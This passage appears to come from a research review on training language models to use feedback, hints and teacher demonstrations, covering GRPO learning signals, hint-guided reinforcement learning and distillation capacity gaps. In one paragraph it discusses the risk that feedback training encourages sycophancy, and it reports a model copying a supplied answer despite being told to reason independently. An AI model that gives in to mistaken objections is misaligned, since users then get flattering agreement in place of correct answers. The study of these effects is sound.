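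After training on mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2 when both had a teacher. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers produced only a slight improvement. The improvement from the first kind of training also carried over to other subjects. With a teacher, the trained model's score rose from 20.5% to 23.6% on ARC-AGI puzzles, from 33.3% to 37.0% on Codeforces and from 42% to 56% on Linguini, while ordinary reinforcement learning left the average unchanged. Two-thirds of the total improvement came from Linguini, so the average gain of 7 points is a poor estimate of the gain on a new task.

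The example conversations suggest that training made the model more likely to try the hints it was given. On a differential equation, the untrained model received a precise correction, argued that it did not apply, and repeated its answer. After another hint, it repeated the answer again without any visible reasoning. The trained model tried to apply each hint and reached the solution on its third attempt. Klissarov and colleagues describe this difference as greater plasticity within the conversation. The untrained model's behavior corresponds to the kind of failure in which a model could follow the advice but does not.

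Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, used a similar method to train Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH. Training conversations lasted at most four turns, but the trained model kept improving for up to ten. A comparison model trained on single answers did equally well on its first attempt but fell further behind with each turn. Training on mathematics also improved the use of feedback on programming problems, and vice versa.

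This study also found that a stronger teacher's feedback helped the untrained student more on new problems, but the teacher's strength mattered much less when its only role was to give the student practice at using feedback during training. Scarce experts would therefore be more useful after the model has learned to use feedback than during this practice.

Another approach is to change the feedback instead of the learner. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic according to how often its comments led to a revision that a judge preferred to the original. This training raised the share of preferred revisions from 70.8% to 81.1% with Llama 2 7B as the critic, compared with 72.4% for a Llama 2 model ten times the size without the training. Training the same critic on a judge's opinion of its comments raised the share only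 to 72.3%. Some errors that look like poor use of feedback therefore come from how the feedback was written, although a judge may prefer a revision that is still incorrect.

Training weakens the link between capability and uptake, but these results don't show that it would remove the link. Klissarov and colleagues compared a trained Flash with an untrained Pro, and the larger model might have moved ahead again after the same training. A model must also have the skill to carry out the advice, and training it to take feedback may not supply that skill. Both groups used problems that a program can check, where the feedback is nearly always sound.

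Klissarov and colleagues say the same training might also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. The design gives reason for concern because the teacher speaks only after a mistake and the conversation ends as soon as the student is correct, so the student never practises defending a right answer against a mistaken objection. Neither group measured how often its trained models gave in to such objections.

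## Help with tasks just beyond the model's reach

Reinforcement learning can make the benefit of a hint last. The model practises a hard problem with the hint, training reinforces its successful attempts, and the model may then solve similar problems alone. This works best on problems that the model fails by itself but can solve with help, because it doesn't need the hint for problems it already solves, and training has no successful attempts to reinforce if it fails even with the hint.

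Machine-learning papers call this in-between range the model's "zone of proximal development", a term from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In reinforcement learning, the range matters for a simple arithmetic reason.

### The learning signal and the pass rate

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

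advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Lu, Diao and colleagues point out in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) that GRPO does not penalise a mistake that every attempt in the group shares.

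Suppose that each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the pass rate. All G attempts in a group succeed with probability p^G, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The remaining probability is the chance of a mixed group, the formula that Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, use:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The variance of the reward measures how much the attempts differ on average. The reward is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). In methods that subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, updates shrink as this variance falls. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which gives similar weight to all groups that contain both successes and failures, so the chance of getting such a group matters more in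 GRPO.

For groups of eight attempts, the two quantities are:

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 94% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 0.01 |

A hint that raises the pass rate from 0.01 to 0.3 raises the chance of a useful group from about 8% to about 94%. The chance falls back to about 8% at a pass rate of 0.99, but by then the model has little left to learn.

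More attempts can replace a hint if the model's pass rate without one is above zero. At a pass rate of 0.01, the model would need about 280 attempts for a 94% chance of a mixed group, compared with 16 if it makes eight attempts without a hint and eight with one.

### Hints after total failure

Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, developed a method called Guide that gives hints only where the model would otherwise learn nothing. They first had GPT-4o write a hint for each of about 94,000 mathematics problems, based on a human-written solution. The hints suggest a general direction without revealing the steps. Training then works as follows:

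1. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem without a hint.
2. If every attempt fails, the model makes the same number of new attempts with the hint in its prompt.
3. A program marks the answers, and GRPO compares all the attempts at the problem, with and without the hint.
4. Training makes the successful attempts more likely in response to the problem without the hint.

The last step needs a correction because the model could see the hint when it wrote the successful attempts. Guide weights each word by its probability under the current model given only the problem, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it given both the problem and the hint. Training became unstable when Nath and colleagues left the hint out of the denominator. It also diverged after about 50 steps when they kept the limit that GRPO normally places on such ratios.

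Their analysis of a single small update shows which problems should benefit most. Guide's expected advantage over ordinary GRPO on a problem is proportional to

p · (1 − p)^k · (average advantage of the hinted attempts)

where k is the number of attempts without a hint. The factor (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of these fail and the hint comes into use. The factor p is there because the update can only reinforce a solution that already has some probability without the hint. If the average advantage stayed the same for all problems, the product would be largest at p = 1/(k + 1), or about 6% for 16 attempts. By this estimate, a hint is most valuable on a problem that the model solves about once in 17 attempts, and worth little on one that it could never solve alone.

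On seven mathematics tests taken without hints, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.4% before training, 49.3% after GRPO, which used no hints in training, and 51.0% after Guide, which used them occasionally. It averaged only 41.0% when every training attempt included a hint, and 40.4% when it was fine-tuned directly on the human-written solutions. The experts' solutions were therefore more useful as a source of occasional hints than as demonstrations, although most of the improvement came from the model's own practice.

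### Why success with a hint may not carry over

A hint can supply the step that the model cannot take by itself. Training then reinforces the rest of the solution, and the model still gets stuck at that step without the hint. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a model fails to simplify x² − 5x + 6. Advising it to try factoring suggests an approach it might have tried anyway, but telling it that the expression equals (x − 2)(x − 3) completes the step for it.

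They measure this dependence as hint reliance, the logarithm of an attempt's probability with the hint minus the logarithm of its probability without it. If p_h is the pass rate with the hint, and R is the average reliance of the correct attempts, then

p ≥ p_h · exp(−R)

When reliance is low, the model could have produced much the same solutions without the hint. The proof also shows that R is at least log(p_h/p), so a hint that raises the pass rate from 0.01 to 0.3 must have a reliance of at least log 30, or about 3.4. Any hint that makes a nearly unsolvable problem solvable must therefore have high reliance, which means that creating a learning signal conflicts with making the result carry over. The inequality describes the model before it trains on the attempts, so only experiments can show how much the training helps.

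HiLL trains a second model to write the hints. For each problem on which all eight attempts fail, this model reads the reference solution and one of the failed attempts, then writes four candidate hints. The learner makes eight attempts with each valid candidate. HiLL rewards the second model for hints that lead to a mix of correct and incorrect attempts, and reduces the reward as the learner relies more on the hint. The learner then trains on the attempts made with the best hint. Unlike Guide, HiLL updates the learner on the prompt with the hint included, so improvement without hints depends on generalisation.

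On a set of mathematics tests, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 21.9% after GRPO, 23.7% after HiLL without the penalty for reliance, and 24.6% with it. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.1%, 42.7% and 44.2%. The penalty added 0.9 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. These differences are small, especially since Xia and colleagues took the GRPO scores from another paper and reported the best of ten checkpoints of their own models. HiLL's training steps took 3.8 times as long as GRPO's for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen, which failed fewer problems outright.

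Low reliance does not guarantee a good hint. One of the two hints that the paper presents as conceptual, about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, suggests a result "just above 25". The correct answer is exactly 25, so the hint nearly reveals it.

In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much a hint should reveal. They compared an abstract cue naming the knowledge needed, the first quarter of a solution, an explanation of why the answer is right, and the answer itself. The more a hint revealed, the worse the trained model did without it. When the prompt included the answer, the model learned to copy it, despite being told to reason independently. By contrast, when feedback serves only the current attempt, it usually helps to tell the learner more.

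### Hints from the model, from a teacher and from worked solutions

A model can write its own hints if it has the right answer. In NuRL, Chen and colleagues' method, the model reads a problem with its answer, explains why the answer is correct, and condenses the explanation into an abstract hint. The expert then only has to supply the answer. The model trains with ordinary GRPO until it stops improving, and after that it gets a hint whenever all its attempts at a problem fail.

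The table compares hint-guided training with GRPO alone for the methods that have results for both. The scores are average percentages on tests without hints, and the set of tests differs between studies. The last column shows the normalised gain over GRPO.

| Study and learner | Source of hints | GRPO alone | With hints | Raw gain (points) | Remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Learner | 35.9 | 37.5 | 1.6 | 2.5% |
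| Same learner | o4-mini | 35.9 | 39.3 | 3.4 | 5.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, OctoThinker 3B | Learner | 42.6 | 44.4 | 1.8 | 3.1% |
| Same learner | o4-mini | 42.6 | 45.7 | 3.0 | 5.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Learner | 79.3 | 80.1 | 0.8 | 3.8% |
| Same learner | o4-mini | 79.3 | 80.7 | 1.4 | 6.6% |
| Xia and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Trained hint writer | 21.9 | 24.6 | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Xia and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Trained hint writer | 41.1 | 44.2 | 3.1 | 5.3% |
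| Nath and colleagues, 7B, longer answers | GPT-4o | 49.3 | 49.6 | 0.3 | 0.6% |
| Nath and colleagues, 32B, longer answers | GPT-4o | 52.9 | 56.3 | 3.4 | 7.2% |

Hints from the stronger o4-mini model added roughly twice as much as the learner's own hints. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B gained the fewest points but eliminated at least as large a share of its errors as the weaker models did. Chen and colleagues suggest its point gain was small because fewer than 2,000 training problems remained after they removed those it already solved every time.

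The two results from Nath and colleagues do not establish that larger models gain more. The same 7B model gained 1.7 points instead of 0.3 when answers had a shorter limit. The averages also give full weight to the very small AIME 2024 test. Guide scored 10 points below GRPO on that test with the 7B model and 12.7 points above GRPO with the 32B model.

The timing of hints also matters. Llama 3.2 3B scored 58.0% on MATH 500 when Chen and colleagues waited for GRPO to level off and then gave hints only after total failure. It scored 53.1% when they waited but then gave hints on every problem, which was below the 56.9% for GRPO without hints. Both this study and Guide found that unnecessary help left the model worse at working alone.

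Parts of a worked solution can also serve as hints. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the model Nemotron-1.5B on problems it rarely solved. The prompts included the first half of a solution at the start of training and only the first quarter later. The model's average score on five competition math tests, taken without hints, rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. Keeping the hints at half throughout gave 60.3%, and a further stage of training without hints added nothing. These gains are measured against the model before this training, so they include the benefit of reinforcement learning itself and do not belong in the table.

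Partial solutions reduce the number of attempts needed because the model has to get fewer steps right in the same attempt. If a model completes each half of a solution correctly once in 100 attempts, it completes the whole once in 10,000. With the first half in the prompt, it succeeds once in 100. The theory of Li and colleagues generalises this saving, showing that a hint can reduce the number of attempts to about its square root. The theory assumes that the model has some chance of producing the hint by itself, which is also necessary for the hint's benefit to carry over to attempts without it.

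The first half of a solution may contain only routine steps and leave out the one where the model gets stuck. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, therefore had a stronger model score the steps by importance. They gave the learner the most important steps, with more for harder problems, and removed them one at a time as training continued. Three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters improved by 5.8 to 9.3 points on average, which again includes the effect of reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether this method beats QuestA, because the same Nemotron model scores 44.0% on AIME 2024 before training in this paper and 61.8% in QuestA, a larger difference than either method's improvement.

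When the learner fails every attempt at a problem, Lu and colleagues use one type of prompt that shows it a correct answer from the teacher and a wrong one of its own, unlabeled, and asks which is correct. Another type collects the learner's wrong attempts and asks what they have in common. The problem keeps returning until the learner solves it in at least half of its attempts, or until it is dropped to make room in the limited store of problems. At a pass rate of one half, eight ordinary attempts include both successes and failures 99% of the time, so the learner no longer needs help.

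They tested learners from the Qwen3.5 family at four sizes, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, with a 27-billion-parameter teacher. Across 31 language, image and video tests, the method outperformed both GRPO and training the learner to imitate the teacher, and the smallest learner gained the most. Smaller learners fail more problems outright, so such help can rescue more of their groups. But the gap to the teacher is also largest for the smallest learner, so these comparisons change both the learner's size and that gap.

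Most published tests of hints use small models, but hints have also been used to train large ones. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists adaptive hints for difficult tasks with rare rewards among the methods used to train a trillion-parameter model.

### Measuring the zone of proximal development

The zone also exists outside reinforcement learning. In *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, Cui and Sachan (2025) measured it for models given demonstrations in the prompt. They sorted queries into those a model answers correctly without demonstrations, those it answers correctly only with them, and those it answers incorrectly either way. The second group is the model's zone of proximal development.

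One study tested eight Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics and on detecting whether a text favours, opposes or is neutral towards a target. Because no one knows the best demonstrations for a query, the study searched a pool for the ones that most increased the probability of the correct answer. With these demonstrations, the instruction-tuned 8B model did about as well on the mathematics as the two 70B models.

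This search requires knowing the correct answer, so the result shows how much ideal demonstrations could help, which is more than a user could expect. A standard method that picks demonstrations similar to the query scored about 20 percentage points lower on average. The search may also overstate learning on the second task, which has only three possible answers, because several demonstrations with the same label could push the model towards that label.

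The zones differ considerably between models. Cui and Sachan measured the overlap between two models' groups as the number of shared queries divided by the size of the smaller group. The table gives the average over pairs of models, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Group of queries | Mathematics | Detecting a text's position |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without demonstrations | 0.84 (0.74–0.89) | 0.70 (0.46–0.91) |
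| Solved only with demonstrations | 0.58 (0.21–0.74) | 0.58 (0.34–0.78) |
| Not solved either way | 0.42 (0.20–0.58) | 0.53 (0.32–0.87) |

Problems that are easy for one model are mostly easy for others, but the problems that demonstrations can bring within reach vary much more between models. Group size may explain some of this contrast, because larger groups overlap more by chance. Even so, with an overlap as low as 0.21, demonstrations prepared for one model's zone can miss most of another's.

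Demonstrations did not consistently help more on harder queries. Cui and Sachan fitted a statistical model that separates how easily a language model solves a query unaided from how much demonstrations add. On mathematics, the two had a weak or moderate positive correlation, so demonstrations tended to add more on easier problems. On the other task, the correlation was negative, so they tended to add more on harder queries. A low unaided score therefore shows that a model could do better, but not whether a given kind of help would achieve that.

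Demonstrations could also turn correct answers into wrong ones. With the standard selection method, these losses reached 14 percentage points on mathematics and 18 on the other task, and for Llama 3 70B they outweighed the gains. When Cui and Sachan used their statistical model to add demonstrations only to the queries likely to need them, six of the eight models could match or exceed their usual mathematics score with shorter prompts.

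The same sorting was useful for training. Cui and Sachan fine-tuned the instruction-tuned 8B Llama model, starting with the examples where they predicted demonstrations would help most. In most comparisons, the model learned faster and ended with better results than when it trained on examples in random order. The examples it failed even with demonstrations were also the hardest to learn through fine-tuning. These results link the benefit of demonstrations in the prompt to the benefit of fine-tuning, though only for one model.

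### New ability or more frequent success

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, to tell whether training gave the model a new ability or elicited one it already had. Training that only makes existing successes more frequent raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged for large k.

Nath and colleagues applied this test to ordinary GRPO, without hints, on Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Before training, the number of test problems that the models failed ranged from 3,195 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1,532 at 72 billion. After training, each model solved about a quarter of the problems it had failed. Larger models therefore newly solved fewer problems, but about the same share of those they had failed. These figures do not subtract any problems that a model could solve before training but not after.

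At every model size, most of the newly solved problems were ones the untrained model had already solved at least once in 16 attempts. The rest may not be new abilities either, because a model with a 5% pass rate on a problem fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time. Nath and colleagues report that Yue and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that such training can reduce the range of problems a model solves in 256 attempts.

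Hints seem to widen the range of problems a model can solve, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B 1,024 attempts at each problem. On MATH 500, the untrained model already solved 96.4% of the problems at least once, and neither GRPO nor hints changed that share. On questions about dates, self-written hints raised the share from 86.4% to 94.0%. On the GPQA science questions, the share rose from 63.6% to 69.7% with self-written hints and to 95.2% with hints from o4-mini. However, the paper also gives 67.2% for the untrained model on GPQA, which would reduce the gain from self-written hints to 2.5 points.

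GPQA questions have four options, which makes pass@1024 a poor measure of ability. A model that guessed at random would almost certainly answer every question correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. A rise from 63.6% to 95.2% may therefore mean only that the model varies its answers more. The date questions, in their usual form, are also multiple-choice.

Competition mathematics provides a better test because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Nemotron-1.5B originally failed all 32 attempts at 11 of 60 AIME problems. After training with partial solutions, it failed all 32 attempts at only five, all of them among the original 11. Six newly solved problems is a small number, and a model with a 2% pass rate on a problem would fail all 32 attempts about half the time.

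Li and colleagues also compared training on easy and hard problems without hints. Training on problems the model already solved at least seven times in eight lowered pass@k at large k below the untrained model's. Training on problems it solved at most once in eight raised pass@k, but slowly. Giving partial solutions as hints sped up progress and maintained or improved pass@k at large k. The choice of problems therefore explains part of the wider range, and hints make training on the hard ones practical.

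Tests of this kind can't prove that a model had no chance of solving a problem before training, since even 1,024 failures in a row are compatible with a pass rate of 0.3%. But someone who needs an answer in one or two attempts is very unlikely to get a solution that appears once in several hundred, so training that makes it common is valuable even if the model could already produce it.

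## Teachers much stronger than the learner

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's complete solutions. Beyond some point, a stronger teacher often doesn't produce a better student, and can produce a worse one, even though it makes fewer mistakes and can solve harder problems. This is called the capacity gap, and there are three main explanations for it.

The student may have too few parameters to compute what the teacher computes. It may lack the background knowledge needed to follow a step that the teacher leaves unexplained. Or the demonstrations may differ so much from the student's own output that imitating them requires large changes to its weights, which can damage its existing abilities.

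The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A student that can't represent the solution has to be larger, and one that lacks knowledge needs training on the subject first. If the demonstrations are too unfamiliar, the same student could learn from demonstrations closer to how it writes.

### The gap in small students

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue et al., 2025) fine-tuned ten student models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on worked solutions to mathematics problems. One comparison varied the length of the solutions. Qwen2.5-32B wrote short ones, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size, wrote long ones containing expressions of doubt, backtracking and alternative approaches. The other varied the teacher's size, using Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each comparison included only problems that both teachers had solved, so the students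 saw the same problems with different solutions.

The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests. A negative difference means the student did worse with the long solutions or the larger teacher.

| Student | Short solutions | Long solutions | Difference | 3B teacher | 72B teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | −4.7 | 20.4 | 16.9 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | −7.1 | 33.0 | 32.2 | −0.8 |
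| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | −3.1 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 1.7 | 42.3 | 48.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 4.9 | 49.9 | 52.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 13.7 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | −3.7 | 18.5 | 16.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | −0.6 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 3.7 | 25.1 | 25.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 58.2 | 3.8 | 53.3 | 57.6 | 4.3 |

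Long solutions were worse than short ones for every student with up to 3 billion parameters and better for every larger student. The larger teacher was worse than the smaller one only for the three students with up to 1.5 billion parameters, although the paper's summary gives the limit as 3 billion in both cases.

The evidence that long solutions hurt small students is also stronger than the evidence that larger teachers do. Long solutions lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 10.7 points on MATH (5,000 test questions) and 7.9 points on GSM8K (1,319). Five questions on a 40-question test account for 2.5 of the 3.5 points that Qwen2.5-0.5B lost with the larger teacher. With pairs of teachers from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, the difference between the larger and smaller teacher ranged from −1.8 to 1.1 points for the three smallest students.

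Li and colleagues tested the role of background knowledge by comparing Qwen2.5-1.5B with a version of the same size specialised in mathematics. The specialised model lost much less from long solutions and gained more from the large teacher, so parameter count can't be the whole explanation. However, the specialised model had probably seen many worked solutions before, which would also make the demonstrations more like its own output.

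Small students may also copy the style of long solutions, expressing doubts about their work without gaining the skill to resolve them. Most of the words that became much more likely after training on long solutions were words like "wait" and "but". The 3B Qwen student's answers averaged about 3,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) after this training, compared with about 600 after training on short solutions. In one example, it kept repeating its reasoning and never stopped.

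### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the gap in a more controlled setting. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text, and the students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The measure is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Their law predicts the student's loss to within about 1%:

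student loss = L_T + (K / L_T^c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁·L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁)

K = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the student trains on with the teacher. L₀ is the loss the student would reach on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the results. The teacher's size doesn't appear in the law because it matters only through the teacher's loss. Two teachers with equal losses should therefore produce equally good students, even if one is large with little training and the other is smaller with more training.

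The first term, L_T, falls as the teacher improves. The second term measures how far the student falls short of the teacher, and it rises as the teacher improves. When the teacher is far ahead, the last factor is close to 1, and the law simplifies to:

student loss ≈ L_T + K / L_T^c₀

The slope of this curve is 1 − c₀·K / L_T^(c₀+1), which is zero when L_T = (c₀·K)^(1/(c₀+1)). Above this value, reducing the teacher's loss also reduces the student's. Below it, reducing the teacher's loss further raises the student's, because the harm from being unable to match the teacher outweighs the benefit of a better example. K is smaller for a student that is larger or has more training text, so such a student can benefit from a stronger teacher.

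Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap is in learning capacity, which includes both what a network can represent and how well training can find it. Their law doesn't separate the two. It also covers only the prediction of ordinary text, so we can't use it to tell when a teacher becomes too strong to teach mathematics.

The benefit of any teacher also depends on how much other training text is available. Distillation did better than ordinary training when there was a modest amount of text, but with enough text the student did at least as well without a teacher.

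### Whether the usual comparison exaggerates the gap

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, accept that the gap exists but question how much it should influence the choice of teacher. They repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on the Qwen students, using the published data and code, and added each student's score before training. In most cases, the students became worse at mathematics whichever teacher they imitated, so the original comparison mostly shows which teacher did less harm. Kajitsuka and colleagues don't establish why this happened, but the extra training may have overwritten abilities the students already had.

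Kajitsuka and colleagues also question a remedy that Li and colleagues proposed, which mixes one long solution with every four short ones. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9 after training on the mixture and 43.4 after training on short solutions alone. But the published code updated the weights a tenth as often when training on a mixture. Kajitsuka and colleagues tested the corresponding mixture of small-teacher and large-teacher solutions with equal numbers of updates, and the large teacher's solutions alone did at least as well. Their test used a 7B student, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for the 3B students in the original study.

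They then designed a comparison closer to the choice a developer would face, with three changes:

- They chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers scored on average more than 30 points above the students.
- Students learned from every problem their teacher had solved, including those the other teacher had failed.
- Every student was smaller than its teacher. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and a 14B model replaced the 3B one as the smaller teacher.

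Training consistently improved the students on 11 tasks in the teacher-size comparison and 10 in the solution-length comparison. The researchers counted a capacity gap when the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest student sizes, but its lead shrank or reversed at larger ones. They found this pattern in eight of the 11 tasks for teacher size, but only two of the 10 for solution length. With Gemma 2 teachers, it appeared in one of five tasks.

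The gap appeared in eight of 11 tasks, but its average effect was small. The next table gives average accuracy across all 15 tasks and four student sizes.

| Training problems | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that the teacher solved | 67.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Only those both teachers solved | 65.7 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 66.1 |

The 72B teacher's main advantage over the 14B teacher was that it supplied more correct solutions. Students of the 14B teacher scored 1.4 points higher than students of the 72B teacher when both groups learned from the same problems, but 0.5 points lower when each group learned from everything its teacher had solved. In a task about closing sequences of brackets, the 72B teacher solved 90 of the 150 training problems and the 14B teacher solved 49. The average difference between their students was 18.5 points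 when the students learned from all the solutions and 3.25 points when they learned from only the shared problems.

Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore recommend the stronger teacher when two candidates differ greatly in performance and training is known to help. The advice is sensible, but their experiment doesn't test the original contrast between a 3B and a 72B teacher. A 14B teacher is already far ahead of a 0.5B student. Most results also come from a single training run, with about 100 test questions per task.

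On three other tasks, the teachers' average lead was between 20 and 30 points. These tasks show how much the benefit can depend on the student's starting ability. The table gives accuracy for the smallest and largest students.

| Task | Student | Before training | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in several steps | 0.5B | 27 | 58 | 89 | 62 | 83 |
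| Arithmetic in several steps | 7B | 95 | 73 | 88 | 96 | 82 |
| Counting objects | 0.5B | 48 | 53 | 40 | 43 | 26 |
| Counting objects | 7B | 82 | 55 | 56 | 53 | 40 |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 0.5B | 29 | 53 | 41 | 55 | 34 |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 7B | 75 | 87 | 88 | 75 | 82 |

On arithmetic, the 0.5B student gained at least 31 points from every teacher, while three of the four teachers made the 7B student worse. The 72B teacher was the best for the smallest student, which is the opposite of what a capacity gap would predict. On counting, the 7B student lost at least 26 points with every teacher.

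### Demonstrations suited to the student

If unfamiliar demonstrations are the problem, choosing more familiar ones from the same teachers should help. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) tested this in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, using two strong teachers that solved the same mathematics problems. For each problem, they chose either the solution the student was most likely to have written itself or the one it was least likely to have written.

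After one pass through the data, likely solutions gave better results on nearly every test for students of all sizes. The table shows the results after five passes. The middle columns give the number of tests, out of ten, on which each choice did better. The remaining tests were ties.

| Student | Likely solutions better | Unlikely solutions better | MATH 500, likely | MATH 500, unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
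| 1.5B | 9 | 0 | 57.6 | 44.4 |
| 3B | 10 | 0 | 66.8 | 58.6 |
| 4B | 6 | 3 | 78.8 | 74.4 |
| 7B | 3 | 6 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
| 8B | 1 | 9 | 92.0 | 93.0 |

The two largest students eventually learned more from solutions they were unlikely to write themselves than from likely ones. The choice of solutions mattered much more for the smallest student, which lost 13 points on MATH 500 with unlikely solutions, while the 8B student gained only one.

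It is unclear how much of this pattern is due to size. The 7B student was specialised in mathematics, and the 4B and 8B students belonged to a newer generation than the others, so the larger students may already have been better at mathematics. Each score is also the highest that any of 20 checkpoints reached on the test itself, so small differences are unreliable.

Dang and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory based on simple linear classifiers. If w₀ is the student's starting weights and w* the teacher's, training ends at:

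w = w₀ + P(w* − w₀)

P keeps only the part of the difference that the training data reveal and the student can represent, so a student with too little capacity learns only part of what the data reveal. In this model, training never moves the student further from the teacher. The theory can therefore explain why a small student gains little from a demonstration, but not why its score would fall below its starting point.

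The best teacher may also depend on the difficulty of the problems. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 0.5B student on either the easiest or the hardest fifth of the GSM8K problems. When the student trained on the easy problems, the 3B teacher gave the best result, 44.0% against 43.2% for the 7B teacher. On the hard problems, the 7B teacher led 42.4% to 42.0%. These differences are too small to establish a rule.

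A second experiment gives better evidence. When the student learned easy problems from the 3B teacher and then hard ones from the 7B teacher, it reached 48.2%, compared with about 45% when it learned everything from either teacher alone. With the order of the teachers reversed, it reached 45.1%. On three other sets of tasks, the original approach beat learning from the better single teacher by 1.6 to 3.7 points with Qwen students.

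### What carries over to human experts

All the teachers in these experiments were language models, often from the same family as the student. Solutions written by people may differ even more from the student's own output. In the experiments by Nath and colleagues, fine-tuning on human-written solutions helped the model much less than practice on its own attempts. It would therefore be worth testing whether training on a small set of expert demonstrations improves a model before paying for a large one.

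Human experts share only part of a strong model's advantage in producing more correct solutions, because their time is limited, while the model can solve thousands of extra problems cheaply. Experts are likely to be most useful for demonstrating solutions to problems that cheaper teachers can't solve. The scaling law is harder to apply to people because they don't provide a probability for every possible next token.

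Unfamiliar style is much less of an obstacle when the expert corrects the learner's own work, because the expert starts from what the learner wrote and may change only one step. The learner may still lack the capacity or knowledge to carry out the correction. Unlike a fixed set of demonstrations, an expert can also see where the learner went wrong and explain that step differently. But an expert who is good at the task may not be able to do this, since strong solvers were often poor teachers in the conversation experiments too.

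## Missing information, unused ability and unstated preferences

Feedback can help a model in three ways. It can supply a fact the model doesn't know, bring out an ability the model has but isn't using, or reveal what someone wants. As models improve, the benefit changes differently in each case, which helps explain why experiments on different tasks find different benefits from expert feedback.

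### One example of each

Suppose a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, and its support assistant keeps quoting 30. A more capable model would make the same mistake, because the change came after its training. Retrying wouldn't help, but one sentence from an employee or access to the current policy would.

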